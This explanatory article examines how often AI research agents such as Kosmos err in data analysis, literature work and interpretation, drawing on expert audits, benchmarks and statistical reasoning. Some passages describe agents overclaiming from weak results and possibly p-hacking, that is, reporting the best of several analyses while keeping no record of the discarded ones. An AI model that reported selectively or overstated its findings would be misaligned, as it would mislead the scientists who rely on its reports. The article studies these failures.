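# Error rates of AI research agents on novel synthesis and interpretation

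## What research agents do and how their errors are counted

An AI research agent is a computer system that carries out many steps of a research project on its own. A scientist supplies a question, usually with some data, and the agent searches the literature, writes and runs analysis code, and reports what it found. The agent is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* that the model alone can neither act nor remember anything from one call to the next. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out actions and keeps a record of the work. The model receives the record so far and picks an action, such as opening a web page or running a script. The harness executes the action and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats.

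A run is one complete attempt at a research objective, and a trajectory is the full record of its steps. Runs usually last hours and sometimes days, and repeated runs differ. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each configuration of an agent five times on astrophysics and genomics tasks lasting at most 20 minutes. In 42% of configurations, some runs finished and others did not. The error rate from a single run is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate in the next.

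Machines that do research are older than language models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) traces them back to the Robot Scientist, a 2004 system that ran the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics. The standard current examples are Sakana's AI Scientist and Google's Co-Scientist (both listed in *Quo Vadis?*, 2026). Kosmos, built by the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, analyzes datasets from many sciences. Other systems include Anthropic's Claude Science and Biomni, which came out of Stanford University (Moran, *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research ‘at expert level’ in less time*). Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have connected language models to a laboratory robot that experiments on brewer's yeast (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*).

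In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. In a December survey, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to keep framing problems and exercising critical judgment while AI takes over exploration and execution at scale.

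### One run, from objective to report

A Kosmos run on data from mouse brains shows the stages (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). In an earlier experiment, activating certain neurons cooled mice into a state resembling torpor, and the cooled mice suffered smaller brain injuries. Mice with the same neurons activated but kept warm were not protected. The objective of the run was to find metabolic changes that might explain this, and the dataset held chemical measurements from 17 brains: six controls, six cooled and five kept warm.

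Planning comes first and recurs throughout the run. In each cycle, Kosmos launches up to ten tasks, split between agents that analyze data and agents that search the literature. It saves summaries of the results in a shared store, which it uses to propose the next batch of tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and involves an average of about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

In the mouse run, the analysis agents rescaled the measurements, compared the three groups and found that the chemistry of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had changed most. The raw ingredients had fallen and the finished products had risen. The literature agent found papers that describe nucleotide recycling as a way for cells to save energy when they are cold or short of oxygen. Kosmos then tested whether the cells were instead making nucleotides from scratch, and ruled this out because it found no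 strong correlation between the products and the starting materials for that process.

That last step is interpretation, and the run's conclusion was stronger than its data supported, even if the code behind the correlation had no errors. The measurements covered only how much of each chemical was present at one point in time. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that determining which pathway was active would take measurements over time.

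Kosmos finishes by writing three or four reports on its main findings, in which every statement cites either a paper or a notebook of analysis code. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes how The AI Scientist starts earlier in the research process, by generating its own ideas within a field the user names, and ends with an automated review of the finished manuscript.

### Structured and open-ended tasks

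A structured task has a fixed question and an answer, or a metric, that someone can check. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a test of computational biology, consists of such tasks. It gives agents the raw data from each of 20 published studies. One of the studies is about how a family of DNA-packaging proteins affects gene activity in fruit fly cells. The agent's instructions specify the tools, settings and filtering rules, as well as which files to produce and in what format. A program compares those files with the ones from the original study. A file passes if its similarity score is at least 0.80, the level at which expert reviewers judged that the main biological meaning survived. The best of 13 models, GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 0.48, meaning that on average it reproduced about half of the files required for a task.

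In an open-ended task, the agent chooses what to test and what counts as an answer. One example is another Kosmos run in biology, which used a dataset of gene activity in brain cells from mice aged 6 to 28 months. The objective was to compare neurons from the entorhinal cortex, where signs of Alzheimer's disease appear early, with hardier neurons from elsewhere in the cortex, and to propose why the entorhinal neurons are vulnerable. Kosmos had no list of analyses to follow, and there was no answer key. It settled on a family of proteins that maintain the cell's outer membrane. These proteins decline with age in the vulnerable neurons, and Kosmos proposed that the decline leaves a signal on the cell surface that prompts immune cells to remove the neuron.

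Checking that open-ended answer took further research because no one could mark it by comparing files. Mitchener and colleagues repeated the analysis, tried it on a second group's mouse data, and looked for the same pattern in human brains.

Some tests fall between the two. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to propose a total of 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to write rubrics listing the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Some follow-ups aim to improve a measurement, such as how fast a function can be reconstructed compared with existing methods. About half are exploratory, meaning the agent must first decide which experiment would answer the question. The rubric makes it possible to grade both kinds, but a paper that satisfies it meets only minimum conditions, which is a weaker achievement than matching a known answer.

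### Two meanings of synthesis

Synthesis means combining several sources or results into a conclusion that does not appear in any one of them. Researchers who test AI agents use the word for two tasks, and readers can easily mistake a score on one for a score on the other.

One job of research agents is to draw a single conclusion from many published studies. Medicine has an established form for this, the systematic review, in which experts collect the studies on a question, weigh their quality and reconcile conflicting results. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on questions from the Cochrane reviews, the best-known collection of systematic reviews, so an agent's conclusion can be compared with the experts'.

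The other job is to say what new results mean in light of the literature. In the mouse experiment, two compounds, betaine and carnosine, rose together only in the cooled brains. Kosmos concluded from this result that the link reflected a temperature-dependent metabolic program rather than an effect of the activated neurons alone. This conclusion is an interpretation statement, a claim about what results mean. The expert who checked it accepted it because the mice kept warm had received the same activation. Mitchener and colleagues call such statements "synthesis" in one place and "interpretation" in another.

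A literature review can miss studies or weigh them badly, while an interpretation can claim more than the experiment could show, even when every study it cites is relevant and every number is right.

### Four units for counting errors

A research agent's error rate depends heavily on whether evaluators calculate it as a fraction of statements, tasks, papers or discoveries.

In an invented example, an agent receives data on two tomato varieties, one of which survives drought. Its instructions are to run five specified analyses and explain the difference. The agent's report contains 40 statements: 24 about the data, 10 about earlier papers and 6 about what the results mean. Experts check all 40 and reject six: two about the data, one about earlier papers and three about what the results mean. Both rejected data statements come from a single analysis, in which the code swapped two sample labels.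 The agent also reports two discoveries: that a certain gene is more active in the hardy variety, and that this gene protects the plant by closing its leaf pores sooner. A greenhouse experiment confirms the difference in gene activity but contradicts the explanation.

| Unit | What the grader counts | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Each claim in the report | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Task | Each analysis in the instructions | 1 of 5 | 20% |
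| Discovery | Each finding the report announces as new | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Paper | The whole report, which fails if any number in it is wrong | 1 of 1 | 100% |

All four rates are correct for the same document. The 15% rate is itself an average across three kinds of statement, with rates of 8% for statements about the data, 10% for statements about the literature and 50% for interpretation statements.

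Counting errors by statement gives the finest detail, but graders can divide the same text into statements of different sizes. Kosmos's evaluators extracted whole claims from its reports, while Jung and colleagues broke each conclusion into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information. If a grader splits one correct sentence into five facts, the error rate falls without any change to the report.

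Averaging scores by task can give files unequal weight. In BixBench3, a task's score is the share of its files that pass, and a model's overall score is the average over the 20 tasks. Most tasks request about five files, but one requests 14, so each file from that task counts for less than a third as much as a file from a task that requests four.

Counting errors by paper can give a much higher error rate than counting by condition, because a single failed condition can fail a whole paper. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) revisited the verdicts on all 135 follow-up papers from *Into the Unknown*. A judge model (a language model that grades another system's output) had checked 2,376 integrity conditions, such as whether the numbers in a paper trace back to recorded results. It failed 469 of the conditions (20%) and 114 of the papers (84%). Anthropic's Claude Opus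 5.5 met 90.4% of its conditions on average, but only 4 of its 15 papers passed.

Arithmetic explains most of the gap between the rate per condition and the rate per paper. If a paper faces *n* conditions and each fails independently with probability *e*, the paper passes with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The average paper faced about 17.6 conditions, so a failure rate of 9.6% gives it a 17% chance of passing, or between two and three papers in 15. Four passed, which is slightly more, as expected if failures cluster in the worst papers. Comparing a rate per paper with a rate per condition therefore requires the number of conditions.

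Readers care most about discoveries, which are also the hardest unit to count. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution can require almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. It can therefore take a long time to learn whether many announced findings are correct. The total number of outputs, including failures, can also be missing. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) notes that people selected which outputs to show in earlier demonstrations of AI scientists, so the successes shown reveal little about how often the systems fail.

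### Precision, recall and F1

An error rate also says nothing about what a report left out. For that, evaluators borrow two measures from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of what a system asserts that is right. Recall is the share of what it should have asserted that it did assert. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent's conclusion on a medical question contains eight facts. The expert review supports six, contradicts one and does not address the last. The experts' own conclusion contains ten facts, and the agent's covers three of them. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 3/10, or 0.30. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.43, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.53. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, so an agent must be both accurate and thorough to score well.

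Jung and colleagues penalize contradictions by multiplying the share of supported facts by one minus the share of contradicted facts. In this example, that lowers precision from 0.75 to 0.66 and F1 from 0.43 to 0.41. With or without this penalty, most of the loss comes from what the agent omitted. Only one of the eight facts conflicts with the review, so an F1 of 0.43 does not mean the answer is 57% wrong.

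Measuring recall requires a list of what a complete answer contains, which a published review can provide. Experts who audit the report from an open-ended run have no such list, so they can measure something like precision but not recall. An agent that reported only safe and obvious findings would do well on such an audit.

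## Why a good score on structured tasks may not carry over

Evaluators like structured tasks because a program can mark them cheaply and consistently. But users of research agents want to know how likely a conclusion from an open-ended run is to be right. A benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) helps with that only if it has construct validity, the degree to which its score supports claims about the ability it was designed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) explains that the idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers study traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly don't check construct validity and report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself.

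Several mechanisms could make an agent's score on structured tasks a weaker predictor of its reliability in open-ended research. Each leads to a prediction that researchers can test with evidence from open-ended work.

### Tests contain what someone can check

Benchmark designers leave out questions whose answers they cannot check. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 81% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some questions from easily available sources, which can skew a test in ways that are hard to notice. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

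Structured tasks leave out parts of research, including choosing the question. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the search for solid materials that carry ions inside a battery. A program can score a prediction of how well a material conducts ions. But someone must first decide whether conductivity is what limits progress in the field, or whether stability or ease of manufacture matters more, and an agent could predict conductivity perfectly without ever making that decision.

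Judging importance is also hard to automate. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in the researchers' own recent preprints. Models' ratings on the same scale never correlated with the experts' above 0.35 for novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. The models rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the experts gave weak ideas low scores. A model that the team trained on the experts' preferences did better, so models can learn some of this judgment.

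A test's format can also affect its results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did, even though tests of the same subject should rank models more alike than tests of different subjects.

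Desai and colleagues also found that model rankings on knowledge tests agreed with rankings on reasoning tests about as closely as rankings on tests of the same kind agreed with each other. A model that does well on one kind of capability test therefore tends to do well on others, which is a reason to expect the ranking of models, though not necessarily their error rates, to carry over to new work. But they used only single-turn tasks, in which the model never has to choose its own next step.

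If structured scores fail to carry over mainly because structured tasks are selected for having an answer key, errors in open-ended reports should be concentrated in the choice of what to test and in claims about what results mean, where no answer key could exist. Statements about data and earlier papers should be about as accurate as structured scores suggest.

### Small error rates multiply

Suppose a conclusion depends on a correct analysis (A), a correct account of the literature (L) and a sound interpretation (I). The chance that all three hold is:

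P(A and L and I) = P(A) × P(L given A) × P(I given A and L)

The second and third factors are conditional probabilities, each the chance that one part is right when the parts before it are right. With invented values of 0.9 for analysis, 0.9 for literature work and 0.6 for interpretation, the product is 0.49. A reader who averaged the three would get 0.8 and expect four sound conclusions in five, when only about one in two would be sound. Raising interpretation, the weakest part, to 0.9 would bring the product to 0.73, while perfecting both of the other parts would bring it only to 0.60.

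Structured tests usually examine one part of a task at a time, with clean inputs, so each score estimates only one factor in the overall success rate. The individual scores can look reassuring even when their product is low.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes what it calls the textbook picture, in which each step fails independently with probability ε, so the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1% per step, that chance is 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100.

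In practice, errors cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used step-by-step labels for agents doing software engineering. The next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If those two rates stayed constant, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong over the long term. If errors occurred independently at that overall rate, 25% of runs would have no mistakes over 28 steps, the average length in the software data. With clustering, about 43% would. A formula that assumes independent errors therefore underestimates both how many runs are error-free and how many errors the other runs contain.

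Errors cluster partly because agents reuse their own work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter or a wrong column can survive in an intermediate table that every later step treats as correct. The final output is then internally consistent but wrong. Agents also repeat their earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that between 20% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resemble this pattern.

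An agent can recover from a mistake if something exposes it. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often overlooked their own errors but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests revealed those errors. Agents operating a computer got poorer feedback and solved the task only 19% of the time. No such test exposes a wrong interpretation, so compounding errors should do more damage in open-ended research than in programming. Conclusions that combine several results should be wrong more often than statements about a single result, and wrong statements should cluster in particular runs.

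### Mistakes that agents share

When failures in different parts of a run overlap, more runs are sound throughout. Suppose the analysis fails in 10% of runs, the literature work in 10% and the interpretation in 40%. If the failures never coincide, only 40% of runs are sound throughout. If the analysis and literature work fail only in runs where the interpretation also fails, 60% are sound. But overlapping failures also make it harder to catch errors by asking a second model.

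Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models checking the same claims. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which the models accept false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, they would both accept a given false claim 0.5% of the time. If the weaker model also makes all of the better model's errors, that rises to 5%, and the weaker model catches nothing that the better one missed.

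Models' measured errors overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models and models from the same developer share more errors. When the checker came from a different model family, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only slightly in one of Gorbett and colleagues' setups, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and rose in another, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

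Bisht and colleagues examined whether different models produce the same ideas in open-ended work. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the text of 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 on biology. For each paper, each model wrote ten one-sentence hypotheses that went beyond the paper's findings. The researchers converted each hypothesis into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

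On the materials papers, two hypotheses about the same paper had an average similarity of 0.72 if they came from the same model and 0.64 if they came from different companies' models. Hypotheses about different papers averaged 0.39. Bisht and colleagues also estimated that ten hypotheses about the same paper contained 2.9 distinct ideas if they came from a single model and only 3.6 if they came from ten different models. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers contained 6.5. The biology papers showed a similar pattern, with estimates of 2.6, 3.1 and 7.4.

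The study's design may have encouraged this convergence. The models were told to base their hypothesis on a gap that the paper itself identified, many of them ran at a low reasoning setting, and the study had no human hypotheses for comparison. Bao and colleagues did compare 26 models with human authors, and found that models that reason at length before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the humans' did, while the other models' hypotheses clustered. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found instead that agents' ideas did not substantially expand the frontier of exploration. The evidence for convergence is mixed, and it is weakest for reasoning models.

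Similar hypotheses can all be correct, but convergence makes agreement between agents less informative. If three agents each had an independent 51% chance of reaching an unsound conclusion, all three would do so about 13% of the time. If they started from the same flawed idea, the figure could be as high as 51%. Repeat runs and AI reviewers are therefore likely to endorse wrong conclusions more often than they would if their errors were independent.

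### Many hypotheses, few of them true

Flawless code can still produce mostly false findings if most of the hypotheses an agent tests are false. The share of findings that are false depends on the prior, the power and the significance level. The prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. The significance level, α, is the chance that a test reports an effect when none exists, and researchers usually set it at 0.05.

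Out of *N* hypotheses, *N* × prior are true, and tests detect a fraction of them equal to the power. The other *N* × (1 − prior) are false, and a fraction α of those pass the test anyway. Dividing the true positives by all positives cancels *N*:

Share of significant findings that are true = power × prior ÷ (power × prior + α × (1 − prior))

John Ioannidis made this reasoning famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). *In Search of the Lost Interaction* presents the same formula as an application of Bayes' theorem, with *R* in place of the prior. The two versions agree if *R* stands for odds, so a prior of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9.

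*Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* works through the case of 1,000 hypotheses with a prior of 10%, shown in the middle row below. All three rows assume a power of 0.8 and an α of 0.05.

| Prior | True effects detected | False positives | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 55% | 440 | 22.5 | 95% |

At a prior of 2%, three out of four significant findings are false, even without any programming mistakes. At a prior of 10%, lowering power to 0.3 reduces the share of significant findings that are true from 64% to 40%.

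Researchers dispute the right value for the prior. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, used 10% as an example. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, objected that scientists may guess right much more often, and that a prior of 55% lowers the false discovery rate to the familiar 5%. Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra*, replied that a single result just under the 0.05 threshold would still have at least a 26% chance of being false under reasonable assumptions.

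The prior probability that a tested hypothesis is true could be higher or lower for research agents than for human scientists. An agent that reads hundreds of papers might pick better hypotheses than a hurried scientist, but it can also test hundreds of them with little effort, so it has less reason to be selective. Ding and colleagues describe tests in which models given only a topic and a research question proposed hypotheses that drifted away from the true conclusion. The hypotheses came closer to that conclusion only as the models received more experimental detail.

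Trying several analyses and reporting the best one (p-hacking) raises the effective α. With five independent analyses of each hypothesis, the chance that at least one gives a false positive rises from 5% to 23%. At a prior of 10%, only 33% of findings would then be true, even with 100% power. Analyses of the same dataset overlap, so the real increase would be smaller. Ding and colleagues note that typical agents keep no record of the comparisons they discarded, which would make p-hacking hard to detect.

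Agents also seem unlikely to hypothesize that an effect is absent. In Bao and colleagues' study, every model proposed such hypotheses less often than human authors, who did so in only 0.8% of papers. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them, and recommends also using agents to try to refute hypotheses. An agent that did this well would report fewer findings, and a larger share of them would be true.

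If this account is right, other researchers should be able to rerun an agent's code and get the same numbers, but they should not be able to confirm many of its findings in new data. These failures should be more common when the agent tests more hypotheses for each finding it reports.

### Help from the question itself

A well-posed question already contains some of the reasoning needed to answer it. For example, the instructions in BixBench3 specify the tools, settings and filtering rules, which an agent in an open-ended run would have to choose itself.

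Wiedmann and colleagues measured how much such help affects scores. Their agents had to find and run specialist models, such as one that estimates a galaxy's redshift, which is related to its distance, from images. Some agents received only the task description. Others were also given the name of the specialist model to use, instructions for running it, or a full recipe for the task. In the main experiments, this information affected scores more than the size of the agent's language model, the time limit or instructions to verify the answer. On a task about DNA sequences, its effect was more than two and a half times that of model size. This ranking did not hold in a later test with Claude Sonnet 5, where the time limit mattered more.

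Models also score higher when they are given answer options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) posed the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without options. Without them, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the number of questions that every model got wrong rose from zero to 10.

Guessing could account for most of the fall in average accuracy. If a model knows the answers to 55% of questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, it scores 66%. Grading may explain some of the remaining fall, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a panel of five judge models marked the free responses. A model can also do better than random guessing by ruling out options, and *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports that agents reached the expected answer this way even without the relevant data. Leakage,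 where a model can get the answer from its training data or the web, can raise scores further.

If a structured question supplies part of the solution, accuracy should drop when evaluators remove the answer options, hints or step-by-step instructions and leave the scientific content unchanged. Agents should also be worse at choosing an analysis than at carrying out one they are given.

### How tests can understate ability

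Structured scores can also be too low, partly because answer keys contain mistakes. Zhang and Li examined 193 questions from a single-cell biology benchmark and identified 22 that could be answered by computing a statistic from the supplied data. For four of these, the data did not support the official answer, so an agent that analyzed the data correctly would have lost credit. Grading software also makes mistakes. Chen first used a program that looked for the first letter in each response, and it misjudged wordy models, in one case by 26 percentage points.

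All-or-nothing grading hides partial success. Only about 21% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave partial credit for near misses on at least some questions. Most of the follow-up papers from *Into the Unknown* failed as a whole, although the judge model marked most of the integrity conditions it checked as passed. Whether it is fair to fail the whole paper depends on which condition it failed, because most of a paper is still usable if it lacks a robustness check but not if it contains an invented result.

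A weak harness can also limit a capable model. When Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a tool that scored their current answer against the reference solution, both models they tested scored higher on every task. Real research offers only partial checks, such as data held back for validation. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to pick the most promising of several runs. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a test of computer tasks, but only from 50.1% to 53.2% on a test of biological data analysis. Bisht and colleagues doubt that better harnesses will close the gap. They cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%.

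Correcting a wrong answer key would raise only the structured score, so the drop from structured to open-ended work would look larger. A better harness could raise both scores and might leave the drop unchanged.

The lack of human baselines is a more serious gap. Only 32.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with people. Without that comparison, it is hard to know what a high error rate on interpretation means, because scientists also find new results hard to interpret, and Ioannidis's paper was about human researchers. If experts with the same data and time also misread 40% of results, the drop in agents' scores from structured tasks to interpretation would reflect the difficulty of research more than a weakness specific to AI agents.

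## Expert audits of statements in AI research reports

One way to measure a research agent's error rate is to have experts check each statement in its report. In November 2025, Mitchener and colleagues, the developers of Kosmos, took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports that they considered representative. They sorted the statements by whether they came from data analysis, scientific literature, or an interpretation that combined the two. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for it.

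The experts supported 79.4% of the statements overall. The rate was 85.5% for data analysis, 82.1% for literature and 57.9% for interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues published these percentages without the counts, but only one set of whole numbers fits all three rates and totals 102 statements.

| Origin of statement | Supported | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
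| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

The last column shows Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of statements and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the interval runs between:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

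For interpretation, this gives 0.57 ± 0.20, so the true rate for statements like these could be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.77.

The gap between interpretation and the other two types is more certain than the rate itself. Experts supported 70 of the 83 statements about data and literature, or 84%. If all types were equally reliable, a gap at least this unlikely would occur about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Interpretations made up 19% of the sample and 38% of the errors, which fits the prediction that errors concentrate where no answer key could exist.

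These calculations understate the uncertainty because they treat the statements as independent, when statements from the same report share a dataset and often build on each other. Three reports are also a small sample of what Kosmos can produce across many sciences.

### How the evaluators reached their verdicts

To check a data statement, an evaluator analyzed the original dataset in Python without seeing Kosmos's code, then compared the result with Kosmos's claim. The numbers did not have to match exactly, as long as the new analysis supported the central idea. To check a literature statement, the evaluator searched published papers for evidence and could accept the statement even if parts of it remained ambiguous. Both rules are lenient, but hiding the code was a good precaution. Evaluators can easily accept a plausible mistake when they read someone else's code, but they are likely to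 get a different answer if they analyze the data themselves.

For interpretations, evaluators instead decided whether each one was a reasonable inference from the report and a short summary of its context. They were told to assume that the summary was correct and not to analyze any data. If Kosmos had swapped two samples and drawn a sensible conclusion from the resulting false pattern, that conclusion would have counted as supported.

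The 57.9% is therefore the probability that an interpretation is sound, given correct results. Suppose an interpretation depends on a single data statement, which has an 85.5% chance of being correct. The chance that the statement is correct and the interpretation is sound is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 49.5%. A sound interpretation can still be false, because "sound" here means only that the inference was reasonable.

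Evaluators could also answer "unsure", for example if a result was unclear or a statement lacked key information. Mitchener and colleagues reviewed these answers. If the statement was the problem, they clarified it or supplied more information, then asked for a definite verdict. They do not report how many statements went through this process, or what happened when an evaluator was unable to do the analysis. Ordinary readers of a Kosmos report get no such clarification, so the published rates may overstate how often statements are accurate as written. With only 19 interpretations, each changed verdict moves their rate by about five percentage points.

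Kosmos's developer, Edison Scientific, was involved in every stage except the verdicts. Its researchers chose the reports, extracted and sorted the statements, wrote the rubrics and handled the "unsure" answers. They also told the evaluators that the statements came from an AI system under development. This doesn't prove bias, and a company trying to make its product look good could have left out the breakdown by type. But Mitchener and colleagues do not explain why they considered the three reports representative, and they give no measure of how often two evaluators would have agreed.

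### What supported and refuted statements look like

The paper's supplement contains one supported and one refuted example of each type, mostly from the experiment on cooled mice. In the refuted data statement, Kosmos reported that among the mice kept warm, the proportion of polyunsaturated fats in a class of membrane lipids fell sharply as carnosine rose. The evaluator found only a weak relationship that was not statistically significant, and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

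The refuted literature statement was partly true. Kosmos wrote that carnosine has a specialized role at the cell membrane, where it binds metal ions and neutralizes certain products of fat oxidation other than aldehydes. The evaluator agreed that carnosine binds metals. But carnosine dissolves in water, which makes a specialized role at the membrane less likely, and the evaluator knew it mainly as a scavenger of aldehydes.

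Evaluators could rate a statement as supported on little evidence. One accepted a statement about peptides that dampen a signaling pathway, citing experiments in breast cancer and heart tissue, but the two references in the supplement are to the same paper.

In the refuted interpretation, Kosmos concluded from a small difference in membrane lipids that cooled mice remodel their membranes to adapt to the cold. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of the membrane lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm mice, a statistically significant difference. The untreated mice, at 30.6%, did not differ significantly from either group. The evaluator doubted that such a small shift would preserve membrane function, but also wrote that there was not enough information to settle the matter. "Refuted" here means that the evidence did not justify the claim, not that the claim was shown to be false.

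The supported interpretation was Kosmos's claim that the link between betaine and carnosine reflects a temperature-dependent metabolic program. One of the supported data statements complicates this claim, because the correlation between the two compounds fell from 0.91 to 0.74 and was no longer significant (p = 0.149) when Kosmos controlled for a third compound, D-xylitol. The context summary in the supplement describes betaine and carnosine as strongly coupled and omits this result. With only about six animals per group, the loss of significance is weak evidence against the interpretation, but an evaluator who had this result in mind might have been more cautious.

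Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos does poorly at interpretation because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The membrane example fits this explanation, but they do not break down the eight refuted interpretations by cause. Under their rubric, evaluators judged whether an inference was reasonable, and even a trivial finding can meet that standard. Overclaiming better describes the fault that evaluators could penalize, and Mitchener and colleagues also report that evaluators noticed excessively strong claims.

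Two of the runs that Mitchener and colleagues showcased have similar problems. In one, on the genetics of scarring in heart muscle, Kosmos and a team of human researchers each identified 32 proteins that might influence scarring, and 31 were the same, with almost identical effect sizes. Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant affects one of the proteins by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule binds. Databases of predicted binding sites list no such site at that position.

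The other run compared the wiring of neurons across species. After Kosmos rescaled the data, the distributions fell onto what looked like a single curve, as human researchers had found. But Kosmos concluded that the distributions differed because they failed a statistical test of similarity. Such tests detect even trivial differences in large datasets, so relying on statistical significance led Kosmos to reject a sound finding.

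In the public announcement of Kosmos, Sam Rodriques and Michaela Hinks, two of Mitchener's coauthors, blurred the difference between types of statement by writing that 79.4% of its "conclusions" are accurate. Most of the 102 statements reported the result of an analysis or the content of a paper. Experts supported 57.9% of the interpretations, which come closest to what a scientist would call a conclusion. Rodriques and Hinks do warn in the announcement that Kosmos often chases significant but scientifically irrelevant findings.

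Edison's later figures do not update the audit. Edison Scientific's undated *FAQ* puts expert agreement with data analysis outputs at "above 75%" but gives no comparable figure for interpretation. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* lists two sets of test tasks, BixBench3 and LABBench2, but no new audit of statements. White, Skarlinski and Hinks (2026), in *Announcing Edison Advances*, say the company wants to understand what mistakes AI scientists make, but they report no error rates. The 57.9% therefore describes the Kosmos of 2025. Language models have improved greatly since then, and the current version may do better.

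### Testing claims against random genes

Repeating an analysis can confirm that a correlation exists in the data, but it doesn't show whether the correlation is remarkable. An average Kosmos run includes about 200 separate analyses and literature searches, and each reported discovery draws on only eight or nine of them. Some patterns will look impressive simply because Kosmos had so many to choose from.

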